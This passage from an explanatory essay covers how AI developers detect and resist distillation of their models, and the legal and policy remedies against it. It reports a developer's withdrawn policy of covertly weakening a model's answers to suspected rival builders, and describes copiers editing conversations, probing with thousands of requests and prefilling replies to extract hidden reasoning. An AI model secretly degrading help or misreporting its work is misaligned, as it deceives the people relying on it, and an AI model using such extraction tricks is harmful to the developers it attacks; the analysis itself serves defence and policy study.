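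A reseller can replace the accounts it loses. Alibaba allegedly used two main pools of accounts, and the first contained nearly 5,000. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the other. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so shutting down one reseller can disrupt several copiers at once, but it also cuts off any ordinary customers who use the reseller.

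Capping each account's use doesn't help much, because the campaigns spread their requests across so many accounts. Moonshot's relayed requests averaged fewer than six per account per day. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 860 each. A programmer who runs a coding agent all day could plausibly make several hundred requests. A cap low enough to hamper Alibaba would therefore annoy legitimate heavy users and have no effect on Moonshot.

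Stricter identity checks would do more, but they are hardest on students, independent researchers and new companies, who have few ways to prove who they are. They also don't stop people who already have inside access. According to the blogger's review, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform in April 2026 to get an Anthropic API key. The key gave access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. Mythos Preview remained accessible for about two weeks. Anthropic shut the contractors out within 90 minutes of learning about the breach.

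### Finding copiers among honest customers

Developers can also look for behaviour that is rare among honest customers. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise them to compare each subscription's price with its usage, and to watch for new accounts that reach their usage limit immediately or traffic on the scale of a large company. Repetition across accounts is another sign.

Distillers are hard to identify because they are rare. If 100 of a developer's 1,000,000 accounts belong to distillers, a detector that flags 95% of distillers and 1% of everyone else would flag 95 distillers and 9,999 other accounts.

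| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Distillers | 100 | 95 |
| Everyone else | 999,900 | 9,999 |

The share of flagged accounts that belong to distillers is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%.$$

A developer that closed every flagged account would lose about 105 honest customers for each distiller it caught. The detector wrongly flags only 1% of honest customers, but they far outnumber distillers.

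Evidence that links accounts to each other can fix this. Suppose the developer next checks whether each flagged account shares payment details, network addresses or prompts with other flagged accounts. If 90% of the distillers' accounts have such links, and only 0.1% of the honest ones do, about 86 distillers and 10 honest customers remain, which is few enough to investigate by hand. The calculation assumes the two tests make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic, because colleagues at an honest company also share a network and a credit card.

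*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reviews several academic detectors that look for unusual queries within a single account, and concludes that a copier with many accounts can evade them because each account looks harmless. To link the accounts, a developer has to keep records of what customers sent, and developers can see the full extent of a campaign spread across several of them only if they share what they find. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, mainly to catch cyberattacks and weapons projects that can't be detected from any single request. The same records could expose a copier's network of accounts. Customers who had arranged for Anthropic to keep none of their data would lose that privacy.

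### Hiding the reasoning

Developers can hide or summarise a model's reasoning trace. This deprives copiers of the best training material without changing the final answer, but it also makes the model harder for outsiders to scrutinise.

Claude's API returns the model's reasoning in an encrypted "thinking block". The customer's software can't read the block, but sends it back with the next message so that Claude can pick up where it left off. Anthropic found that copiers were editing the earlier conversation to make Claude print the block's contents. In response, as Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains, the API now checks that each block comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if anything has changed. On some models, only the account that created a block, or one linked to it, can use it, so a copier whose account Anthropic has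 banned can't continue with the same blocks from an unlinked account.

The rule also breaks legitimate software, because programs that run AI agents routinely edit conversations. They shorten old messages to save space, insert reminders, and add or remove tools partway through a task. Anthropic offers replacements for the most common edits. Customers can also choose to have the affected blocks dropped, but then Claude continues without its earlier reasoning and may use many more tokens. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Anthropic applied the rule only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because it saw most of the abuse in new accounts. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the rule applies to all accounts.

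Fable 5 went further than earlier Claude models. According to the blogger's review, a smaller model replaces most of the text Fable 5 writes between tool calls with a shorter paraphrase. In *Fable 5 as an agent*, a developer complains that customers can't opt out and that Anthropic's documentation didn't mention the paraphrasing. Anthropic tested its summaries by fine-tuning base models on transcripts from its service. Models trained on transcripts with the summaries improved clearly less at agentic coding and cyber tasks, while the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic calls these defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

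A copier can also keep trying until something works. Anthropic describes a company that sent more than 12,000 requests to find out which would reveal Claude's reasoning. At that volume, even a defence that failed once in a thousand tries would have failed about a dozen times. Claude rejected the vast majority of the requests, but the few successes were enough for the company to plan a larger campaign.

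*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026), an outside study, found that small models trained on what current APIs reveal did about as well at mathematics, after reinforcement learning, as models trained on the full traces. The study covered only mathematics and trained models with at most 3 billion weights. But almost any serious copier will do reinforcement learning after distillation, so tests that stop before it, including Anthropic's, probably overstate how well a defence works.

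Anthropic reported in October a 90 to 99 percent reduction in harvested data, but this covers only the copying it knows about. At Alibaba's peak rate, a 90 percent cut would leave 300,000 exchanges a day. In under three days, a copier could still collect 800,000, the number of samples DeepSeek used to distil R1. After a 99 percent cut, that would take almost four weeks.

### Making the answers bad to learn from

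A developer can also return usable answers that are poor training material. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this by changing how the model being copied picks each token. The developer can't know which model a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in.

The developer starts by choosing an ability to protect, such as mathematics. It calculates $g$, the direction in which a small change to the proxy's weights $\theta_P$ would most increase the proxy's loss on mathematical problems. It then makes a copy of the proxy with its weights moved a tiny distance $\epsilon$ in that direction, so that the copy is slightly worse at mathematics. Each time the teacher is about to write a token, the developer runs both versions of the proxy and gives every possible token $x$ the score

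$$\hat\Delta(x) = \frac{\log p(x;\theta_P+\epsilon g) - \log p(x;\theta_P)}{\epsilon}.$$

The score is positive if the worsened proxy likes the token more than the original does. Training on such a token would push the proxy's weights in the harmful direction, and the developer hopes it would do the same to the copier's student. Finally, the teacher picks its token from adjusted probabilities. At ordinary temperature, if $q(x)$ is the teacher's own probability, the new one is proportional to

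$$q(x)\,e^{\lambda\hat\Delta(x)},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. With invented scores and $\lambda = 0.5$, three possible tokens might change like this:

| Token | Teacher's probability | Score | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | −1 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.25 | +1 | 0.46 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0.06 |

The teacher model now produces B almost as often as A. The customer loses little if both are reasonable ways to continue, but gets a worse answer if B is the start of a mistake.

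Savani and colleagues tried this with a 7-billion-weight teacher and a 3-billion-weight student from a different family than the proxy. They could make the student worse than it had been before distillation while the teacher still got 70% of its problems right. Making the teacher's choices more random did the same damage only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. The method is clearly better than adding randomness, but it still harms the teacher. In the range where the teacher's accuracy stays above 70%, the student loses about 40% of its accuracy when the teacher loses 20%, and few customers would accept a model that had become a fifth less accurate. Running the proxy twice for every token also takes more computation. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) adds that accuracy alone overstates how usable the teacher remains, because its reasoning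 must also stay fluent enough for people to use.

Cruder alterations do even worse. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine defences on a student model that learned from 10,000 answers. The copier was naive and trained on whatever answers it received. The table gives the mathematics results for the strictest version of each defence, with the teacher's loss shown as a share of its undefended score.

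| Defence | Student's score | Teacher's loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | – |
| Paraphrase every answer | 69.4% | 8% |
| Make 30% of answers wrong | 66.6% | 24% |
| Cut answers off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 13% |
| Remove the working | 31.4% | 84% |

Paraphrasing a model's answers slightly improved the student model trained on them, and adding deliberate errors hurt the customer far more than the copier. Removing the working from answers was the only defence with a large effect, but it did not protect programming ability, where the student's score rose from 91.5% to 93.9%.

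Even that one success is hard to interpret. The defence deletes the reasoning after the teacher has finished, so a correct answer should survive, yet the teacher's own score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. Jiang attributes this to the loss of the reasoning. The deletion may also have damaged many of the answers, in which case the student did badly partly because its training data was broken. Frontier developers that hide the reasoning still return a complete answer, so neither figure applies directly to them.

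*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports a better result from rewriting the teacher model's reasoning after it is produced. Student models trained on the rewritten text scored about 10% on a broad test of knowledge, near the score expected from guessing. Swapping only 30 tokens in each reasoning trace had little effect.

Such results depend heavily on assumptions about how hard the copier tries. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, argue that every test should specify three limits on the copier: how many requests it can make (the query budget), how many different questions it has (the data budget), and what the API lets it send and see (the interface profile). Savani and colleagues had assumed one request per question and no tidying of the answers. Libon and colleagues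 kept the same 5,231 questions and models but allowed a more persistent copier. At the milder settings, a copier with twice as many requests as questions recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. Depending on the assumed budget, the same defence could remove 40% of the student's accuracy or only a few percent.

The larger budget is hard to rule out because honest customers would need it too. If a defence makes the model wrong more often, a customer who needs a right answer will ask again, and a copier can do the same. Some APIs also let the customer write the opening of the model's reply, which nearly cancelled the defence in Libon and colleagues' tests. Anthropic has removed this option from Claude, starting with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

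Further training also weakens the protection. Javaheri and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling at strengths that cut the teacher's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. After reinforcement learning, students trained on answers from the two milder settings almost caught up with a student trained on unaltered answers. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage to the student's performance, but it also made the teacher nearly useless.

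### A defence that spares individual customers

Diao and colleagues try to avoid this trade-off by leaving the teacher's probabilities unchanged and controlling the random numbers the model uses to pick among likely tokens. Their method sorts requests into groups by meaning and counts how many times each account has asked something in each group. The group and the count together determine the random numbers. A single account gets fresh numbers every time, so its owner notices nothing. But the fifth question about discounts from one account gets the same numbers as the fifth from any other. Similar questions then tend to get similar answers, so a copier with many accounts collects many near-duplicates.

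Suppose the copier has $K$ accounts that each make $T$ requests. The theoretical bound on the error caused by limited data shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{KT}$ if the answers are independent, but only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ if all the accounts receive identical answers. With 50 accounts, identical answers make the bound about seven times looser. In practice the questions fall into $N$ groups, and the bound behaves like $1/\sqrt{NT}$, plus a fixed error because questions in a group differ. A copier that wants many different skills therefore loses less.

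Diao and colleagues tested the method by training student models on answers from a large Qwen model, with ten wordings of each question. GSM8K, like MATH, is a set of math problems, and HumanEval tests programming.

| Test and student | Before | Normal answers | Linked answers | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 36% |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math 7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 26% |
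| MATH, Llama 8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 39% |
| MATH, DeepSeek-Math 7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 19% |
| HumanEval, Qwen 7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 44% |

With the defence in place, the copier still kept between 56% and 81% of what it would have gained. The effect is modest, but the developer doesn't have to identify any copiers to get it, so the base-rate problem doesn't arise. The defence mainly inconveniences honest researchers who query a model from many accounts. The tests did not include reinforcement learning afterwards, and asking every question in ten wordings probably favoured the defence.

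### Claude Fable 5 and secretly weakened answers

Weakening answers only for suspected copiers leaves most customers unaffected, but the developer has to decide whether to tell the people it suspects. In June 2026, Anthropic learned how customers feel about this.

Anthropic opened Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, three weeks before the date a Moonshot employee gave when defending Kimi K3. Anthropic withdrew the model for part of that time, but Moonshot may have had some access before July. In the system card, a 319-page document about the model's safety, Anthropic disclosed that Fable 5 would deliberately give weaker help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage. Anthropic could weaken the help by changing the customer's prompt,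 steering the model's internal activity or adjusting some of its weights, and it would not tell the customer. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

These limits targeted customers who used Claude to help build a rival model, which Claude's terms forbid. Fable 5 also had safeguards against distillation, cyberattacks and biological weapons, but those were visible. Anthropic argued that secret limits would avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms".

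Researchers objected within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected their reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the limits "secret sabotage" and said they strengthened the argument that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else's. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about medical researchers whose projects involve AI.

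Most of this anger was about the secrecy. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert found the visible cyber and biology filters frustrating but accepted Anthropic's right to use them. A customer who gets a refusal can go elsewhere, but one who unknowingly gets a worse answer may blame their own work or publish a result based on it. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* wrongly reported that the documentation had not disclosed the limit, which was in a paragraph few customers would have come across.

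Anthropic changed its policy by the next day. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize," a spokesperson told Goldman. Anthropic kept the restriction, but Fable 5 would now notify customers when it refused a request or passed it to a less capable model. Anthropic warned that more innocent requests might trigger the safeguards while the company refined them.

Visible limits also have drawbacks. Anthropic said that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback to another model, but the fallbacks that did occur affected some users much more than others. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate the model, and that the fallback rate on one programming benchmark was 100%.

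Safeguards can also prevent copying. When Fable 5 detects a request about cyberattacks, it hands the request to Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic found that this reduced Fable's performance on cyber tasks to about Opus 4.8's level. Zhipu allegedly tried to distil Fable's cyber abilities and gave up. According to Anthropic, its staff copied Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model instead, because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

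Three months after the apology, the NSA, CISA and FBI advised American developers to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. A copier that gets a refusal knows it has to change accounts, but one that gets subtly bad answers may train on them. Anthropic seems to have already used a similar tactic. Libon and colleagues note that a March 2026 leak of its coding agent's source code exposed a feature that silently added fake tools to some sessions.

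The agencies' advice is narrower than Anthropic's abandoned policy because it concerns only distillation, not AI research in general. But it relies on the same sort of guess about a customer's purpose. With the detector in the earlier example, 105 honest customers would get worse answers for every distiller, and they wouldn't know to complain. The agencies also report that Chinese companies run sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. If so, covert changes may mostly fool customers who don't check. The advice makes sense only after a developer has linked an account to a known campaign, and by then the developer could close the account instead.

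### Marks that survive copying

Watermarks and fingerprints are meant to prove copying after the fact. In a simple scheme, the owner uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half at each position, in a way that looks random to everyone else, and makes the model slightly prefer one half. A student trained on the answers may pick up the same preference. Suppose the owner later examines 10,000 tokens written by a suspect model. An innocent model would choose from the preferred half about 5,000 times, with a standard deviation of

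$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} = 50.$$

If the suspect model does so 5,200 times, that count is four standard deviations above what chance predicts. An innocent model would reach it in about one of every 30,000 tests. The owner needs only the suspect model's text, so this test could in principle be used on a closed model, which the method of Rawat and colleagues usually can't be.

Earlier research reviewed by Diao and colleagues found that traces of a text watermark can persist in a student model even when only a small part of its training data was watermarked. But a watermark that a student can learn is also easier for others to notice. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) measures this in models that control robots, using a detection score where 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect. A well-hidden watermark disappeared in the students, with scores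 of 0.504 and 0.508, while a more repetitive one scored between 0.74 and 0.87.

*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) aims to make a small mark in a teacher's output easier to detect in a student. It uses the proxy from antidistillation sampling to predict which changes a student is most likely to absorb, and the teacher makes those changes. The researchers report that owners can then detect distillation reliably. Javaheri and colleagues are sceptical of subtle patterns in general because rewording the text often destroys them.

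*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the owner also has to add the mark before it releases the model. The mark may make the model slightly worse for everyone, and it can't help with answers that copiers have already collected. It also doesn't show how a developer got the text, which may have been on the web. A strong mark, together with account records that tie the same developer to the requests, would be much better evidence than either alone. By the time the owner has this evidence, the copier already has the ability, and the owner's options depend on the law.

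## What rights the law gives against copying

Suppose a firm opens accounts with a frontier developer under false names, collects a million answers and trains a competing model on them. Under American law, the developer has good claims over the false names but weak ones over the training, so a firm that used its real name and paid the normal price might well win in court.

Variant's *License to Distill* draws this distinction while reviewing the claims Anthropic could bring. Variant is a venture capital firm that regards distillation as a check on the largest developers, so it has a stake in the answer. Its analysis builds on Henderson and Lemley's *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), a law review article on whether AI developers can enforce their terms.

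### Breaking the terms of service

The obvious claim is breach of contract. The firm accepted the developer's terms when it opened each account, and American courts routinely enforce terms that a customer accepts by clicking a button. The three largest American developers all have terms that forbid building competing models, though the wording differs slightly.

| Developer | What a customer may not do | Rights in the answers |
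|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Use the service to build a competing product or train a competing model | Go to the customer, if any exist |
| OpenAI | Use output to develop models that compete with OpenAI | Go to the customer, if any exist |
| Google (Gemini API) | Use the service to develop models that compete with it | Google claims no ownership |

OpenAI's clause covers how the answers are used afterwards, so it more clearly applies to a customer who collected them for another purpose and later decided to train on them. Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared these three companies' terms with those of xAI and DeepSeek, and found that the restrictions varied substantially in how strict and specific they were. Anthropic's terms also require accurate account details and forbid customers from sharing logins, reselling access or bypassing its protective measures. The firm that used false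 names has therefore broken the rules on access as well as the ban on training.

Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would enforce the ban on training. A software company licenses something it owns, but AI developers probably own no copyright in their models' answers and perhaps none in the weights. Henderson and Lemley compare the developers to a dictionary publisher trying to control how readers use the words they look up. They also think courts should not enforce the ban, because it discourages good-faith research, restrains competition and gives developers something like a copyright where none should exist. They would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI are harmful than leave that to private contracts.

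A court could reach the same result through preemption, the doctrine that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Contract law is state law and copyright law is federal, so a contract that works too much like a copyright may fail, even if nobody holds a copyright in the material. In 2024 a federal judge in California applied the doctrine against the social network X, which had sued Bright Data for collecting and selling its users' public posts. X did not own the posts, and the judge objected that its standard terms would "entrench its own private copyright system". AI developers are in a similar position when they assign ownership of their models' answers to the customer and then forbid the customer to learn from them.

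A good reply to this argument, which most courts accept, is that a contract, unlike a copyright, binds only people who have made a promise. Variant cites a 2017 review of four decades of decisions, in which the legal scholar Guy Rub found that courts seldom strike down contracts on this ground. The main exceptions concerned free public websites, whereas API customers pay for what they get. The judge in X's case also said that negotiated contracts between sophisticated companies did not raise the same concern. Henderson and Lemley's argument is therefore stronger against terms that anyone can accept with a click than against a contract negotiated with a large customer.

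When Reddit sued Anthropic for collecting posts in breach of Reddit's user agreement, Anthropic replied that Reddit's claims were really about copyright and belonged in federal court. Anthropic would have to argue the opposite if it sued a distiller. A federal judge rejected Anthropic's argument in March 2026 and sent the case back to a state court. The judge's reasoning would help Anthropic in a suit against a distiller, but the judge was deciding only which court should hear the case, and Anthropic has since repeated its argument in the state court.

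Even if the developer won, it might not recover much. A million answers of 5,000 tokens each come to 5 billion tokens, which would have cost the firm $125,000 at Claude Opus 4.8's price of $25 per million tokens. The developer has therefore already received its normal price. Its main harm is losing customers to the new model, and that loss comes from the training. X failed on a similar point, because the only harm it properly described came from the copying and selling of posts, not from Bright Data's access to the site. If the firm had used cheaper subscriptions, the developer could ask for the difference between what the firm paid and the API price, but that would be less than $125,000.

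A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it. If the firm had bought the million answers from a data vendor, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, it would never have accepted Anthropic's terms. Anthropic could sue the vendor, but to win against the firm it would have to show that the two had acted together. A breach is hard to prove even when the firm opens the accounts itself. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* points out that the developer must establish who acted, under which account, with what intent and with what measurable harm, when the copier has spread its requests across proxies to hide those facts.

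### Copyright

Copyright would suit a developer better than a contract, because it binds people who never signed one. But the developer must identify a work that the firm copied, and each possible work presents a problem.

The firm copied only the model's answers. The US Copyright Office has repeatedly said that AI-generated material needs a human author to qualify for copyright, and a model doesn't count as one. Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo have argued that the people who build a machine, or the person who uses it, often contribute enough to count as the author of its output. Even if they are right, Anthropic's terms assign any rights in the answers to the customer, which here is the firm that copied them.

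The weights are numbers produced by a training process, and copyright does not cover processes or methods. The firm that copied the model also never saw the weights. Most of the training data belongs to other people, some of whom are suing the developers for using it.

If a court did find a valid copyright, the firm would plead fair use. The developer's best precedent is a 2025 decision that rejected this defence from ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had trained a legal research tool on summaries from Westlaw, a competing service. The precedent is weaker here because people had written those summaries, the judge limited the decision to AI that doesn't generate text, and ROSS appealed. Anthropic would also be attacking a defence it relies on itself. When authors sued Anthropic, the judge accepted that training on books was fair use, and the settlement concerned only the pirated copies.

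A separate law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, forbids breaking the technical locks that protect copyrighted works. It has the same weakness, since it applies only when there is a copyrighted work behind the lock. Using false names also may not count as breaking a lock. One court dismissed a claim against a company that had used somebody else's password to get into a rival's database, because the company had bypassed the owner's permission without defeating any technology. But another court thought Ticketmaster was likely to win against a seller of bots that defeated its CAPTCHA tests.

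### Trade secrets

Trade secret law does not require human authorship. It protects valuable information that the owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret, and it forbids acquiring that information by improper means. A court can also order someone to stop using a stolen secret, which is the remedy developers most want.

Federal trade secret law treats reverse engineering as proper. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, by the American law firm Beck Reed Riden, says an honest distiller is obviously comparable to a reverse engineer, since the customer buys a product, studies how it works and builds a competitor. But the statute lists "misrepresentation" among improper means, so a firm that lied about its identity may lose this defence.

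The developer must then identify the secret that the firm took. The most helpful precedent is *Compulife v. Newman*, which the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in 2020 and again in 2024. Compulife kept a database of life insurance rates, and anyone could get a quote from it free on the web. A competitor used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes. The court held that the database could remain a secret even though every quote was public, and that using a bot to take more than any person could collect by hand may be improper. In 2024 it upheld a judgment against the competitor.

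A distiller also sends far more requests than an ordinary customer, and every answer is available to anyone with an account. But Compulife's quotes came straight out of its database, so anyone who collected enough of them had a large part of the secret itself, whereas a million answers from a language model contain none of its weights. Sokhansanj adds that the Compulife case also involved claims of copied software code, and thinks a trade secret claim over distillation as developers have described it is very unlikely to succeed. Beck Reed Riden cites a theory that avoids this problem by treating everything the model has learned as the secret. According to Variant, no court has accepted a model's answers as a substitute for the secrets behind them.

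The developer has a stronger case if the firm obtained hidden reasoning traces. Sokhansanj concedes that this would be a different case, but wrote in July 2026 that there was no evidence that distillers had obtained full traces. Anthropic has reported a partly successful attempt to obtain its traces. Because Anthropic encrypts them, it could say exactly what the secret was and how it had tried to protect it.

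No court has yet ruled on such a claim. Sokhansanj mentions a recent suit over jailbreaking that settled before a judge ruled on the merits. He appears to mean *OpenEvidence v. Pathway*, in which OpenEvidence accused Pathway, another medical AI company, of using a false identity to extract OpenEvidence's system prompt, the hidden instructions that guide a model. OpenEvidence has made similar allegations against Doximity.

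Developers have been more willing to sue over departing staff. xAI accused OpenAI of acquiring xAI's trade secrets through employees hired from xAI. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case because xAI had not connected the alleged thefts to anything OpenAI itself did. The complaint gave no good reason to think that OpenAI had encouraged the employees, and it did not allege that OpenAI had received or used what they took.

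A developer suing a distiller could more easily connect the defendant to the taking, as long as it could trace the accounts, because the defendant sent the requests. The developer would still have to prove what the defendant did with the answers. xAI's case ended before reaching that question, which Beck Reed Riden expects to be one of the hardest in AI trade secret litigation. Statistical tests of whether one model was derived from another might help if a court accepted them as evidence that the models' resemblance had no innocent cause.

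### Unauthorised access to a computer

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation. A claim under the Act does not depend on training, so a developer relying on it avoids most of the difficulties described so far.

Not every breach of a service's terms is hacking under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who took money to search a database did not violate the Act, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. A customer who obtains access to a model honestly and trains a competing model on its answers is in much the same position.

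The firm that uses false names is at greater legal risk, especially if it opens new accounts under other names after the developer has closed its first ones and told it to stay away. Courts have accepted in web-scraping cases that returning after a ban, including through fake accounts, can be access without authorisation. Sokhansanj also cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld convictions of people who had entered other people's details on a public state website to obtain protected records. Distillers who use API keys stolen from customers would be close to that case. The firm's first set of false accounts is harder to judge, because the developer did grant it access, although it was deceived about who the firm was.

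To sue under the Act, a developer must show at least $5,000 of loss. Some judges count the cost of investigating the intrusion and strengthening the system, and a developer would easily spend that much tracing a network of accounts. Others count only damage to the computers, which even a million paid requests would not cause.

The same distinction applies to the smaller claims. Unjust enrichment, a claim to recover a benefit that someone gained unfairly, failed against Meta when authors alleged only that it had copied their books. Reddit's unjust enrichment claim survived the preemption challenge because Reddit alleged that Anthropic had bypassed safeguards and misrepresented what it was doing. A claim for interference with the developer's servers would probably fail, because the servers exist to answer paid requests.

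### Why developers have not sued

No frontier developer appears to have sued anyone for distilling its models. Henderson and Lemley found in 2025 that no developer had sued for damages or an injunction under its terms of use, and that the only enforcement had been some account suspensions. When Anthropic made its first accusations in February 2026, Lichtenberg noted that it had announced no lawsuits against the companies it named. Several months later, Variant still discussed Anthropic's legal claims as hypothetical.

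Henderson and Lemley suspect that developers avoid suing because they might lose. Cautious companies will obey a developer's terms even if it never sues, but losing a lawsuit would show every competitor that the ban on training was worthless. Suing would probably also force the developer to disclose how it identified the copier's accounts, which would help the next copier avoid detection.

The main obstacle to enforcing these rights against Chinese companies is that so much of the conduct takes place abroad. Sarah Tishler, a litigator quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, said it would therefore be "very challenging to address it through a U.S. court". Variant calls Anthropic's claims a right without a remedy because Anthropic could win a judgment but would rarely be able to enforce it. Alibaba may be an exception, since it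 has shares listed in New York and sells cloud services in the United States.

The developers therefore have their best legal claims against the companies that are hardest to bring to court. They could easily sue an American start-up that openly trains on their models, but they would have to rely on the ban on training, which is the weakest part of their case.

### Suing in China

An American developer could also sue in a Chinese court. China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law has a general clause that lets courts protect an advantage a business has earned through its own investment, even if the business holds no copyright, patent or trade secret.

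In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court applied this clause to an AI model. Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, had trained a model that made people look like comic-book characters, and the camera app B612 offered a similar effect. The court ruled for Douyin, finding that the two models' structure and parameters were highly similar and that B612's operator could not show it had developed its model independently.

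This is close to a right that American developers lack, one based on the money and work that went into a model. But that case concerned the weights themselves. A distilled model has different weights from its teacher and often a different design, so a developer could not prove distillation by comparing the two models.

An amendment to the law, in force since October 2025, better fits the case of the firm that used false names. It forbids businesses to use fraud or circumvent technical controls to obtain or use data that a competitor lawfully holds. A court would have to decide whether a developer "holds" the answers its model writes on request when the terms assign them to the customer. The court would also be ruling on accusations that China's government has called groundless.

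### Bills and sanctions

A bill in Congress would have the American government act against copying in ways that companies can't. The bill, H.R. 8283, dates from 15 April (U.S. House of Representatives, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). A week later the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 43 votes to none, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Just Security reported earlier in the year that the bill might become part of the annual defence bill. Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

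As Just Security describes it, the bill would work in stages:

- Within 180 days, the government would identify foreign organisations that had extracted capabilities from American models, and the account networks that helped them.
- It would report to Congress 30 days later, publish a list of attackers, and update its findings every year for three years.
- A committee of officials would vote on whether to add each of them to the Entity List.
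- The president could freeze their American assets, but would not have to.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) puts the bill's cost at $35 million up to 2031, if Congress provides the money. The assessment the bill requires could be valuable even without sanctions, because it would have to examine how much the accused companies depend on distillation.

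The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, thinks existing law is probably too weak to stop state-linked extraction on an industrial scale, but wants the bill changed so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research. Industry groups have complained about the cost of compliance for cloud providers. Freezing a Chinese developer's assets would also raise awkward questions for American companies that have built products on its open-weight models. Sokhansanj also worries about proposals to punish distillation as trade secret theft. He thinks that once the government adopted that definition, private plaintiffs would use it too, and developers would gain a property right in their models' answers without a proper debate in Congress.

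A second bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, is much milder. Proposed by the Republican Pat Harrigan and the Democrat George Whitesides, it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), the institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing around open models. Harrigan fears that China is deliberately staying six to twelve months behind and distilling American models for 5 to 10 percent of the cost until American companies run short of money, though he offered no evidence for those percentages.

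The government could add Chinese developers to the Entity List without a new law. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June 2026 that an interagency committee had approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies in 2025, but the Trump administration held off to avoid a confrontation with Beijing. The case against DeepSeek included an official's charge that it had supported China's military and intelligence operations. In November the government did list a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba and six other companies. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives the reason as suspected diversion of AI chips to China, not distillation.

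A listing would probably not stop a company from copying. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, yet Anthropic accuses it of copying Claude in the summer of 2026. The list restricts exports, and it is unclear whether answering a prompt counts as one. That is presumably why the House Select Committee wants the law to treat remote access to a model as an export. Hansen, however, writes that a listing obliges American AI companies to block traffic from the listed organisation. The government has moved faster on computing power. The Business Times reports that since 19 November a Commerce Department rule has required licences meant to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres, whether or not those companies have copied anything.

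## Whether cheap imitation weakens the incentive to build better models

Weak legal rights matter less to a developer that can recover its costs before a close copy appears. According to the free-riding argument, developers often can't, so they will do less research. Economists were debating this problem long before language models existed, and some think imitation can increase research.

### Why markets may pay for too little research

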